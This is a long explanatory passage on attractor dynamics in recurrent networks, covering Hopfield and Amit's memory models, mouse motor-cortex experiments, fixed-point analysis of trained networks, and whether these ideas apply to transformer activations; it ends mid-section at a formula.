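# Attractors and neural trajectories in recurrent networks, and whether they describe transformer activations

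## States, trajectories and attractors: the ideas needed

A recurrent neural network is a network of simple units, or neurons, whose activity at one moment helps determine their activity at the next. If such a network runs for long enough, its activity often settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor. Neuroscientists have used attractors since the 1980s to explain how cells that individually retain a signal for only a fraction of a second can together hold a memory. Machine-learning researchers later used the same mathematics to work out how trained recurrent networks do their tasks. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are built differently. Most send their activity through a stack of layers once and then stop. Whether the attractor description also applies to them depends a good deal on what terms such as "state", "trajectory" and "attractor" mean, and most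 of these terms can be defined using a single neuron as an example.

### One neuron

Take a neuron whose activity is one number, x. At every tick of a clock, a new value x' replaces the old one:

x' = tanh(2x)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. The 2 is the strength of the neuron's connection to itself.

The *state* of a network is the list of numbers (activations) that describes it at one moment. The list has one entry in this example, but a network of a thousand neurons has a thousand entries, so its state is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The *update rule* is the function that turns the current state into the next one, here tanh(2x). A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states. Starting from 0.1, the trajectory is 0.10, 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94, 0.95, and then it stays at about 0.957.

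A *fixed point* is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. The neuron has three fixed points, 0 and about ±0.957, which are the solutions of x = tanh(2x). Near a fixed point, one update multiplies a small deviation by the slope of the rule, which here is 2(1 − x²). At zero the slope is 2, so a deviation of 0.001 doubles at every step and the state is far from zero within about ten steps. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so deviations die out. A state moved from 0.957 to 0.80, for example, returns through 0.92, 0.951 and 0.956. Zero is therefore an unstable fixed point and the other two are stable. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) gives the general result that whenever a neuron of the form tanh(wx + b) has three fixed points, the middle one is unstable and the outer two are stable.

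*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an *attractor* as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The points 0.957 and −0.957 are each attractors. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that end in it. Every positive number is in the basin of 0.957 and every negative number is in the basin of −0.957, with zero as the boundary. This is a small computation, because the final state keeps the sign of the starting value and discards its magnitude. For example, 0.1 and 0.9 both end at 0.957. John Hopfield's 1982 network used this principle to store whole patterns.

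Feedback alone does not guarantee that a neuron has two stable states. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) proves, for a slightly more general neuron, that without input there is one stable state when the strength of the self-connection is between 0 and 1, and two when it is above 1. If the strength is 0.5 instead of 2, the activity fades to zero from any starting value, so the final state does not depend on the start. An attractor can also consist of several states. If the strength is −2, the neuron ends up alternating between 0.957 and −0.957, and that pair of states is the attractor. Larger networks can have chaotic attractors, on which the state keeps changing without ever repeating.

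### Several neurons

With more neurons, one slope is no longer enough. The *Jacobian* is the matrix that says how a small change in the state changes the next state: the entry in row i and column j is the effect on neuron i of a small change in neuron j one step earlier. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, derive its use in a few lines. Write the state as a fixed point plus a small deviation, expand the update rule around the fixed point, drop the terms that are smaller still, and what remains is

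next deviation = J × deviation

where J is the Jacobian at the fixed point. Along certain directions J simply multiplies the deviation by a number, an eigenvalue. (Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, and the deviation then rotates while it grows or shrinks.) If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, the fixed point is stable. One eigenvalue with a magnitude above 1 makes it unstable, and a magnitude of exactly 1 is the borderline.

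In two or more dimensions, a fixed point can be stable in one direction and unstable in another. Such a point is called a *saddle point*. Suppose we add a second variable y, with the rule y' = 0.5y, to the neuron x. At (0, 0) the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so the origin is a saddle that repels along x and attracts along y. A trajectory that starts at (0.01, 0.8) first moves toward the saddle, reaches about (0.08, 0.10) after three steps, and then turns toward the attractor at (0.957, 0). If x started at −0.01 instead, the trajectory would follow the mirror-image path to the other attractor. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, point out that in large networks a saddle with a single unstable direction can gather a large volume of states and then send each one to one of two attractors.

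If the rule for x becomes x' = x and y' = 0.5y stays the same, every state with y = 0 is a fixed point, and every other state moves toward that line. This is a *line attractor*, a continuous line of fixed or nearly fixed points. Here the eigenvalue along the line is exactly 1. A position on the line can store a graded quantity, not just the yes or no that two separate attractors can store. Khona and Fiete's example from the brain is a circuit, found in animals from fish to primates, that holds the eyes still at whatever angle they have reached, even in the dark.

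Holding a value this way requires precise tuning. With x' = 0.99x, the stored value falls to 37% of its size in a hundred steps. The points on the line are then *slow points*, states that the update rule changes only slightly, and they may still be good enough if the task ends before the drift matters. The network corrects disturbances across the line but not those along it, so Khona and Fiete expect noise to make the stored value wander further the longer the network has to hold it.

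### Networks with an input

So far nothing from outside has touched the network. The general recurrent update is

h' = F(h, u)

where h is the state (researchers usually write h, for "hidden") and u is the input at that step. The word "state" needs slightly more care here, and Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, supply it: the state is whatever, together with the present input, determines the future without any need for the past. An *autonomous system* has the same update rule at every step and receives no changing input. A driven system does receive one.

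The same network can be driven at one time and autonomous at another. Jalan and colleagues describe reservoir computing, in which an outside signal drives a fixed random network while a program fits the output weights. The network's output then replaces the signal, and the loop runs autonomously.

With an input u, the single neuron's update becomes x' = tanh(2x + u). Suppose the neuron starts at rest at −0.957. An input of 1 that lasts two steps raises the state to −0.42, and the state falls back when the input stops. A third step raises it to +0.16, past the boundary at 0, so after the input stops the state climbs to +0.957 and stays there, which records that the input occurred. Under any constant input above about 0.53, the lower attractor does not exist. Fixed points in a driven network therefore depend on the input, and Sussillo and Barak hold the input constant when they look for them.

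When the input keeps changing, the attractor can move. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) documents this in the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates an internal state over a series of ticks. At each tick, the current input defines a strongly attracting fixed point, where the largest eigenvalue typically has a magnitude of 0.15. By the next tick the fixed point has moved, and the state follows about one step behind. Such a system shows *contraction*, meaning that repeated updates under the same input shrink the distance between two states, even though both states keep moving.

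Brains always receive input, so requiring strictly autonomous dynamics would rule out every experiment on them. Khona and Fiete require only "effectively autonomous" dynamics, in which, over the period that matters, the input stays constant and does not favour one candidate attractor over another.

### The transformer forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. This vector is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. In the smallest GPT-2, the residual stream has 768 entries per token and the model has 12 layers.

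Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information between tokens. For every token it computes a weighted average of vectors derived from that token and the ones before it, and the weights depend on how well a "query" computed from the current token matches a "key" computed from each of the others. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately through a wide bank of neurons. Both parts add their results to what is already there:

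m = x + attention(x)
x' = m + MLP(m)

or, for short, x' = x + attention + MLP. In most models a normalization step also rescales the vector before each part uses it. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on the inner workings of transformers, describes attention and MLP layers as "reading" from the residual stream and "writing" to it, and that vocabulary has stuck. Some newer designs depart from the plain sum; *Loopback Transformer* (2026) lists several that mix multiple streams or use attention to combine the outputs of earlier layers.

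A forward pass ends after the last layer, when the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary and turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Because attention passes information between tokens, the full state at a given depth is the set of all their vectors, which is 7,680 numbers for a ten-token prompt in the smallest GPT-2. Researchers often follow the vector of a single token, which is only part of the state. The other tokens then act on it like an input that changes from layer to layer.

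A recurrent network run without input for three steps computes F(F(F(h))). This is equivalent to a three-layer network whose layers all have the same weights, and L steps likewise give L layers. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (2016) develops this correspondence for residual networks, the layered networks from which the transformer takes its running sum, and treats weight sharing as optional. An ordinary transformer does not share weights between layers. Three of its layers compute F₃(F₂(F₁(x))), where the three functions differ, so one layer may leave a state unchanged and the next may move it.

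Treating the layer number as an input lets us write the whole stack as one rule, but that input changes at every step, so the system is driven. If we instead make the layer number part of the state, the rule is constant, but no state can be a fixed point because the layer number always increases.

### Three candidates for time

"Converges over time" has a clear meaning for a recurrent network, but it is ambiguous for a transformer because at least three things could count as time.

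The most common choice is to treat each layer as a time step. Farid (2026) does this in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, but warns that each layer has its own weights and that the forward pass lasts only between 6 and about 100 steps, so ideas that refer to the long run need short-run substitutes. Al Mubasher and Awad instead class a feedforward network, one whose activity passes through its layers once, as static because no state survives from one evaluation to the next. They count a transformer as a dynamical model only because it can process a sequence step by step. This disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it is a reminder that a path through layers is a trajectory only in a loose sense.

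A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so each pass can serve as a time step. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) writes the update as h' = F(h), with the same weights on every pass. Some versions add small corrections specific to each pass, so their update rule is only nearly constant. A block of 4 layers that runs 8 times has an effective depth of 32 but only 4 layers' worth of weights. The number of passes can also be increased after training, so the model's long-run behavior matters in practice. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) interprets a fixed point, a representation that further passes leave unchanged, as finished reasoning.

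When a language model generates text, it produces one token, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. The weights stay the same, so each step applies the same rule, although that rule includes a random draw unless the program always takes the most likely token. The state is the entire text so far. It grows with every step, so it can never return to an earlier value. As Farid notes, a claim that a model has fallen into a loop is really a claim about its most recent tokens.

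Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call the path of one token through the layers "vertical" and the path of the newest token's vector from one generation step to the next, at a fixed layer, "horizontal". Nothing guarantees that the two behave alike. One horizontal step contains a complete vertical run, and activity could spread apart in one direction while it settles in the other. Names of models are a poor guide to which is meant. The *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), for example, carries its final state from each token to the next, whereas most looped models repeat their layers at each token separately. (Farid also counts training as a kind of time, but training changes the weights, and the activations only as a consequence.)

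### Four tests

Khona and Fiete list the evidence that would establish attractors in a brain circuit. The circuit's states should stay within a small part of the state space and return there after a disturbance. The same set of states should also persist across conditions, including after specific input has stopped. These criteria lead to four questions when adapted to artificial networks, where experimenters can see the update rule and alter any number in the state.

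1. Is the same rule repeated? If it isn't, a fixed point of one step has no special standing at the next.

2. Does the state return after a push? In a network that never comes to rest, the comparison is with an undisturbed run: does the disturbed trajectory rejoin it? A yes is necessary but proves little alone. Khona and Fiete warn that a purely feedforward connection can erase a disturbance just as quickly, simply by failing to transmit it. A layer that multiplies y by zero removes any push along y in one step, and no attractor is involved.

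3. Do many starts converge on a few distinct ends? The rule x' = x fails because every start stays where it is. The rule x' = 0.5x fails in the opposite way, since everything ends at zero and the end carries no information about the start. (For a line attractor, "a few ends" becomes a line within a much larger space.) The starts also have to be more varied than the ends, because simple inputs will produce simple activity in almost any network.

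4. Does the convergence do work in the computation? The neuron x' = tanh(2x) passes the other three tests, but whether its settling is of any use depends on what else in the network relies on x. Convergence can also be a by-product of the design. In the Continuous Thought Machine, *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* reports attracting fixed points before any training, with eigenvalues even smaller than in the trained model, so attraction by itself is no sign of anything learned. Better evidence comes from moving the state into another basin and watching the behaviour. Khona and Fiete describe such an experiment on mice that had to remember one of two choices for about a second. When researchers disturbed a region of the motor cortex during the wait, its activity either returned to the state it had been heading for or jumped to the alternative, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong choice.

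## Memories as attractors: the models of Hopfield and Amit

The single neuron in the previous section has two stable states, enough to remember one yes-or-no fact. John Hopfield, a physicist at Caltech and Bell Laboratories, worked out how to give a network a stable state for each of many chosen patterns. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) gives the example of a memory that stores the reference for a physics article by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve the whole reference, and an ideal memory would also cope with the misspelling "Vannier". Such a memory is content-addressable, meaning that part of an item can be used to retrieve the rest without knowing where the item is stored. In a network, the item is an attractor, the fragment is a starting state in its basin, and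 recall is the trajectory from the fragment to the item.

### Hopfield's network

Each of the N neurons has a state Sᵢ of +1 (firing) or −1 (silent). Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but the ±1 version, which Amit later adopted, makes the arithmetic simpler. The neurons update one at a time in random order. A neuron adds up the states of all the others, each multiplied by the strength Jᵢⱼ of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and takes the sign of the total:

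aᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Sⱼ

Sᵢ' = +1 if aᵢ > 0, and −1 if aᵢ < 0

If the total is exactly zero, the neuron stays as it is. The weights come straight from the patterns. If ξ is a pattern and ξᵢ is the state of neuron i in it, then

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ, with Jᵢᵢ = 0

where the sum runs over all the stored patterns. A pattern strengthens the connection between two neurons that have the same state in it and weakens the connection between two that differ. Researchers call this a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that connections grow between neurons that are active together. Nothing here resembles the long training of a modern network, since storing a new pattern takes one addition per weight.

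Nothing so far guarantees that the network will settle. Hopfield proved that it does by assigning a number, the energy, to every state:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

The energy is low when neurons with a positive connection are in the same state and neurons with a negative connection are in opposite states. Physicists use the same formula for a magnet whose atoms each point up or down.

Suppose neuron i updates. Only the terms that contain Sᵢ can change. Each of them appears twice in the sum, once as JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ and once as JⱼᵢSⱼSᵢ, and if the weights are symmetric (Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ) the two are equal. The ½ cancels the doubling, so these terms come to −Sᵢaᵢ in total, and the update changes the energy by

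ΔE = −(Sᵢ' − Sᵢ) aᵢ

If the neuron keeps its state, the energy change is zero. If it flips, Sᵢ' − Sᵢ is +2 or −2, with the same sign as aᵢ, so ΔE = −2|aᵢ|. Because every flip lowers the energy, the network can never return to a state it has left, which rules out cycles. A network of N neurons has only 2ᴺ states, so the flips must eventually stop at a fixed point, where every neuron's state matches the sign of its total input.

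### An example with four neurons

Suppose a network has four neurons and stores one pattern, (1, 1, −1, −1). The weights ξᵢξⱼ/4 are +¼ between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 3 and 4, and −¼ between every other pair. The network starts from (1, −1, −1, −1), the stored pattern with neuron 2 flipped.

The energy of this state is minus the sum of JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ over the six pairs. The three pairs that include neuron 2 contribute −¼ each and the other three contribute +¼ each, so the energy is 0. The total input to neuron 2 is

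¼(1) − ¼(−1) − ¼(−1) = 0.75

which is positive, so neuron 2 flips from −1 to +1. The formula gives an energy change of −2 × 0.75 = −1.5. A direct count agrees, since all six pairs now contribute +¼ and the energy is −1.5.

The order of the updates does not affect the result here. In the starting state, neuron 1 receives +0.25 and neurons 3 and 4 receive −0.25 each, so all three keep their states if they are updated before neuron 2. Once neuron 2 has flipped, every neuron receives an input of size 0.75 with the same sign as its current state, so further updates change nothing.

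With only 16 states, it is possible to list what happens from all of them:

| Neurons that differ from the pattern | Number of states | Energy | Where the network ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | the pattern |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | the pattern |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | either end, depending on which neuron updates first |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | the mirror image |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 | the mirror image |

The formula always creates a second attractor along with the first, its mirror image (−1, −1, 1, 1). The six states in the middle row show why Hopfield had the neurons update one at a time. If all four neurons updated simultaneously from any of these states, they would all flip, then all flip back at the next step, and the network would alternate forever.

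### How well it recalls

Hopfield ran simulations with 30 and 100 neurons. With 30 neurons and five random patterns, about 85% of random starting states ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image. Another 10% ended in stable states that had no obvious relation to the stored patterns, and the remaining 5% ended very close to a stored pattern. Hopfield also started the network from altered copies of a pattern. With up to five of the 30 neurons changed, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time. With 12 changed, the rate fell to about 20%, twice the chance rate.

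Patterns that are too similar interfere with each other. In a network of 100 neurons, two random patterns differ at about 50 of them. When two stored patterns differed at 30 neurons, both were usually stable. At 20, the stable states were usually still distinct but had shifted, and at 10 they often merged.

Hopfield's model is one of the clearest examples of computing by attractors. Its update rule stays fixed, and its state returns to the attractor after a small disturbance. A network of 30 neurons has about a billion possible starting states, which settle into a handful of final states. These final states are the memories, so recall depends on the network settling into one of them.

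### Amit's calculation of the limit

The number of patterns cannot grow without limit. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 neurons, five patterns were almost always stable, but with 15 only about half came back with fewer than five errors and the rest drifted to something quite different. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per neuron. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky, three physicists in Israel, then calculated it for very large networks with methods from the theory of disordered magnets. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, measure recall by the *overlap* of the state with a stored pattern:

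m = (1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢSᵢ

An overlap of 1 means perfect recall, 0 means no better than chance, and the fraction of wrong neurons is (1 − m)/2.

When the state of a network of N neurons exactly matches one stored pattern, that pattern contributes a signal of about 1 in the correct direction to each neuron's input. Every other pattern contributes a random positive or negative amount, typically about 1/√N in size, so p patterns together produce noise with a standard deviation of about √(p/N). For 1,000 neurons and 100 patterns, this is 0.32, and the noise reverses the sign of the input in fewer than one neuron in a thousand.

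But the errors feed back. Wrong neurons weaken the signal and increase the overlap with other patterns, which adds noise and causes further errors. In a simplified form that leaves out randomness in the updates, Amit and colleagues derive the condition

m = erf( m / √(2αr) )

where α = p/N is the number of patterns per neuron and r is the factor by which the feedback increases the variance of the noise. The error function erf converts the ratio of signal to noise into the fraction of correct neurons minus the fraction of wrong ones. The overlap therefore has to be large enough to produce itself.

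Up to α = 0.138 there is a solution with m close to 1. At the limit, m is 0.967, so about 1.5% of the neurons are wrong, and r is about 1.5. Beyond the limit the only solution is m = 0. As patterns accumulate, recall therefore remains nearly perfect up to the limit and then collapses for all the patterns at once. The longer paper that followed, *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), adds simulations in which some overlap survived beyond the limit, but with too many errors for useful recall. The 1985 calculation assumes a symmetry that fails at very low levels of randomness, so the true limit may be slightly above 0.138.

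The result also settled a disagreement about how many patterns a network can store. Gérard Weisbuch and Edward Posner had proved that the original patterns are exactly stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them, where N is the number of neurons. This limit is about 72 patterns for 1,000 neurons, and it becomes a smaller fraction of N as the network grows. Hopfield's estimate for 1,000 neurons was about 150. The proofs concerned recall without a single error, whereas Hopfield had allowed a few errors, and tolerating a small number of errors greatly increases capacity.

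Amit and colleagues also described attractors that don't correspond to any stored pattern. Some of them, the spin-glass states, have no substantial overlap with any pattern. Others are *mixture states*, which overlap with several patterns. A network can settle as firmly in a mixture state as in any other attractor. In the simplest mixture, each neuron takes the state that it has in at least two of three patterns, so the mixture matches each pattern in about 75% of the neurons.

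Stable mixtures of this kind exist only below about 0.03 patterns per neuron. Above that, noise from the other patterns makes the mixtures unstable but leaves the pure patterns stable. Randomness in the updates has a similar effect, so a moderately random network can be a more reliable memory than one with no randomness. A stored pattern can also be stable without having the lowest energy. In a network of 1,000 neurons, the stored patterns have the lowest energy only up to about 51 patterns. Between 51 and 138 patterns, the spin-glass states have lower energy, but the energy barrier around each stored pattern grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so a state that starts near a pattern stays there.

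The collapse is awkward for a model of the brain, because an animal that kept learning would sooner or later lose everything. Hopfield had already described one way out. If each weight can take only a few values, say the whole numbers from −3 to 3, new patterns gradually overwrite old ones and the network keeps the recent ones. (Modern Hopfield networks, which a later section takes up in connection with attention, raise the limit itself by changing the energy function.)

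### From magnets to the cortex

Amit and colleagues treated recall as a pattern of activity that a stimulus provokes and that persists after the stimulus ends. Physiologists had seen something like this in monkeys since the early 1970s. When a monkey has to remember a cue for some seconds before responding, some neurons in its prefrontal cortex fire faster throughout the delay, even though the cue is gone. If that delay activity is an attractor, the stimulus only has to move the network's state into the attractor's basin, and the connections between neurons then bring the network to the attractor and keep it there.

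Amit (1989) developed this view at book length in *Modeling brain function*. The book opens with method, including what it means to model a brain the way physicists model matter, before turning to neurons and synapses. In the preface, Amit attributes the impact of such networks partly to concepts that "appear plausible upon introspection" and partly to the clarity and detail of the quantitative analysis. Seeming plausible on introspection is weak evidence for a theory of the cortex, and the quantitative results applied to a network that differed from the cortex in obvious ways. In Hopfield's model with ±1 neurons and random patterns, half of the neurons fire in each memory, and the network has no resting state for when it is not recalling a memory.

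Amit and Brunel (1997), in *Model of global spontaneous activity and local structured activity during delay periods*, dealt with both problems. They used integrate-and-fire neurons. Each one adds up incoming pulses, slowly leaks the total away, and emits a pulse (a spike) when the total reaches a threshold. Cortical neurons fire a few spikes per second even without a stimulus, so the model first has to reproduce this background activity. Amit and Brunel found that background activity of 1 to 5 spikes per second is unstable if all the neurons excite each other, which is one reason to include neurons that inhibit others.

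In this model the background activity is itself an attractor, shared by the whole network. If learning sufficiently strengthens the connections among neurons that respond to the same stimulus, additional attractors appear. Amit and Brunel describe how, in each one, a small group of neurons fires at a higher rate while the rest stay at the background rate. After an unfamiliar stimulus the network returns to background activity, but after one that resembles a learned stimulus the corresponding group keeps firing at the higher rate. In Hopfield's simple network, if the threshold is raised, every neuron falls silent from any starting state that doesn't resemble a memory, and this silence indicates that the input is unfamiliar.

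Physiologists could test the spiking model's predictions by recording from single neurons, and Amit's group also tried to explain existing recordings. In 1988 Yasushi Miyashita had trained monkeys on unrelated pictures that always appeared in the same order. The delay activity for pictures that were neighbours in the sequence became correlated. Amit and others showed in the early 1990s that an attractor network produces the same correlations if its weights also contain links between successive patterns. A model in which each picture leaves its own lingering trace would not predict these correlations.

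### The test in mice

Persistent activity alone does not show that a network has an attractor. The activity could come from slow processes inside each neuron or from a steady outside signal. A more direct test is to disturb the activity, as in the mouse experiment at the end of the previous section.

Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues published that experiment in *Nature* in 2019. The choice was between licking left and licking right, and a cue before the wait indicated which to do. During the wait, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a region at the front of the brain, fire differently depending on the coming choice. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues, 2025) models the same region and uses a time constant of 40 milliseconds for a cortical neuron. A signal that decayed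 at this rate would shrink by a factor of about ten trillion over the 1.2-second delay in that paper's task, so something has to keep renewing it.

The first possibility was that the cells change their own properties during the delay, either by responding more slowly or by firing in longer bursts. According to the Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019), the researchers recorded from inside individual neurons and injected current into them, and found no slowing and no change in the number of bursts. This left the network as the remaining explanation. The article illustrates two versions of that explanation with a ball on a surface. On flat ground, which represents a continuous attractor such as a line attractor, the ball stays wherever a push leaves it. In a landscape with two valleys, a small push has no lasting effect, but a large one sends the ball into the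 other valley.

Inagaki and colleagues then briefly disturbed ALM during the delay, in mice whose neurons they could control with light. The activity either recovered or switched to the end point for the other choice, as expected with two valleys. On flat ground, it would have remained halfway between the two end points.

During the delay, however, ALM's activity rises steadily as the moment to respond approaches, which would not happen in a network at rest in a fixed point. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) lists three possible explanations: the state is sliding along a continuous attractor, it is approaching a discrete attractor, or an outside input is moving a discrete attractor and the state with it. The review favours the third because of the quick recovery and the sudden switches. The end points therefore depend partly on input from outside the region, so the network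 is a driven system in the sense of the previous section, and the attractor is a property of the cortex and its input together.

### Which pushes change the choice

The experiment does not show what moves the activity from one valley to the other. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues studied this in a recurrent network that they trained to reproduce recordings of 7,884 ALM neurons, with one model neuron for each recorded neuron. Pushes along certain directions reliably reversed the outcome, although these directions hardly distinguish left from right trials and each account for only 1 to 4% of the variance in the activity. Pushes along the "choice dimension", the direction in which left and right trials differ most, had little effect early in the delay, and the state soon rejoined its original trajectory.

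The same pattern held when they disturbed a few model neurons for 100 milliseconds. Disturbing 20 to 30 of the neurons most closely aligned with one of these other directions flipped the choice, although the firing rates of these neurons differed between left and right trials by only about 0.3 spikes per second. For the neurons most closely aligned with the choice dimension, the difference was about 15 spikes per second, but disturbing them only reduced the signal while the disturbance lasted.

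This is possible because of *non-normal amplification*, in which a disturbance grows for a while even though it eventually dies out. Two variables are enough to show it:

x' = 0.5x + 4y
y' = 0.5y

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the origin is stable. A push of 0.1 on x halves at every step. A push of 0.1 on y also fades, but meanwhile it sends x to 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 over the next four steps. If a second attractor lay beyond a basin boundary at x = 0.3, the push on y could carry the state across the boundary, while the equal push on x could not. In the network fitted to ALM, this amplification happens in about ten dimensions before the activity settles into one of two discrete attractors.

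These pushes took place in a model, but Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues note that experiments which stimulate small groups of real neurons with light gave similar results. The finding supports the two attractors while it undermines a habit in the study of them. Researchers often look only at the dimensions that best separate the conditions of a task, and here those dimensions reveal where the activity ends up but not what decides it. (Random pushes outside the ten dimensions had no effect, so it isn't the case that any hidden direction will do.)

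### Objections to attractors as cortical memory

Hopfield's proof assumes symmetric weights, which the brain does not have. A synapse carries signals one way, so neuron A can drive neuron B without receiving anything back. Hopfield tested the effect of asymmetry by deleting one of the two connections in every pair. Errors became more common, but stable memories remained. The signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of √2, which roughly halves the capacity at the same error rate.

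Hopfield also tried random weights, with no symmetry and no stored patterns. A network of 30 such neurons still usually reached a stable state, and 50 runs with the same weights but different starting states led to only two or three end states. Occasionally the network alternated between two states or wandered irregularly within a small region of about 25 effective states out of a billion. The energy argument partly explains this. Without symmetry, the change in energy at each flip is the sum of a term that is always negative and a term that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the energy still tends to fall, as it would in a symmetric network with some randomness. The simulations used small networks and do not prove that large asymmetric ones settle.

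The all-or-nothing neurons were a lesser problem, since *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons* (Hopfield, 1984) extended the model to neurons with graded output. Asymmetric weights can also be useful. The amplification in the ALM model depends on them, because a stable network with linear updates and symmetric weights cannot enlarge a disturbance even temporarily. Hopfield also used them to make one memory lead to the next, although sequences of more than four states never worked.

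A more persistent objection is that a fixed point suggests constant activity, but real neurons fire irregularly during a delay, and many change their rate as it goes on. Some are active early and others late. If the activity passed along a chain of neurons, each firing briefly and triggering the next, it could bridge the delay without any fixed point.

Irregular spikes are compatible with attractors in Amit and Brunel's model, where average firing rates are stable even though individual spikes can come at random times. Changing rates are harder to account for, but activity may change in some directions while the direction that carries the memory stays stable. In the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), the choice dimension remains stable throughout the delay. Recordings from prefrontal cortex are consistent with this for choices that an animal reports with an eye movement. Much of the variety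 among neurons comes from a few population patterns that begin at different times, and most of these patterns are persistent. Brief sequences occur around the eye movement, not in the delay before it.

This reply lets almost any recording fit the theory, because some directions may change freely and outside input may move the attractor. Only experiments that disturb the activity can then count strongly for the theory. For example, *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* (2026) plots neural activity in mice that had to wait after a tone. Activity in ALM and a neighbouring motor area moved within about 200 milliseconds to what looks like a fixed point, while activity in the sensory areas looped back to where it began. Attractor theory predicts this, but the plot shows only two dimensions, which hold about 22% of the variance in ALM,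 and the state could be drifting in any of the others.

In *Convergent information flows explain recurring firing patterns in cerebral cortex*, Guarino, Filipchuk and Destexhe (2025) attribute recurring activity patterns to the way signals converge, without needing attractors. Khona and Fiete's warning about feedforward connections applies here, since a pathway that leads many inputs to the same output will look like an attractor in a recording. The switches in ALM are harder to explain this way, because the activity remained at the new end point after the brief disturbance had stopped.

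The same brain region can also work differently in different tasks. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025) studied mice that had to learn when to lick instead of in which direction. ALM and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, together behaved as an integrator, which gradually accumulates a quantity and here served as an adjustable timer. Two valleys would be of little use for that task. A line attractor is a better candidate for graded quantities, and *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for one in the mouse hypothalamus.

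Sequences and attractors can also be parts of the same mechanism. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in which separate groups of neurons represent different future moments, and attractor dynamics across these groups help the circuit settle on a plan. When the researchers trained recurrent networks on planning tasks, the networks came to work on similar principles that nobody had built in.

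The experiments support some parts of Amit's programme much better than others. Inagaki's study found two stable states in the motor cortex, which is good evidence that the cortex uses attractors but little evidence about whether it stores hundreds of memories the same way. The mice chose between two actions and held the choice for about a second, and the activity was as much a plan to move as a memory of a cue. A Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons, by contrast, holds up to 138 patterns and can complete any of them from a fragment.

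## Finding the fixed points of a trained network: Sussillo and Barak

Hopfield and Amit knew where the attractors of their networks should be because the stored patterns had been written into the weights by formula. In a trained network, the attractors aren't known in advance. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples, without specifying how the network should produce those outputs. David Sussillo and Omri Barak, then at Stanford and Columbia, searched trained networks for fixed points. They hypothesized that these points, and the way the state moves near them, would reveal how the network does its task.

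### Searching for states that barely move

Sussillo and Barak treat time as continuous, so in this section F(x) is the velocity of the state x (how fast each of its numbers is changing) and not the next state. In their networks, the velocity of neuron i is

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ) + input

where Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. Left alone, each neuron's activity decays to zero, while the other neurons and the input push it up or down. At a fixed point, every velocity is zero.

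The obvious way to find a fixed point is to run the network until it stops, but this finds only attractors. Running the equations backwards in time finds points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds a saddle, because in both cases the state escapes along some direction. Sussillo and Barak therefore define a function that measures how fast the state is moving:

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

Here |F(x)|² is the sum of the squared velocities, so q has the form of the kinetic energy of an object with mass 1. It is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else. An optimisation program can then look for fixed points by changing x, in small steps, so that q goes down. (The network itself need not go downhill on q when it runs, as Hopfield's network does on its energy.)

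The single neuron x' = tanh(2x) shows the difference. For a network that updates in steps, the velocity is the next state minus the present one, and Al Mubasher and Awad write q in this form. For this neuron,

q(x) = ½(tanh(2x) − x)²

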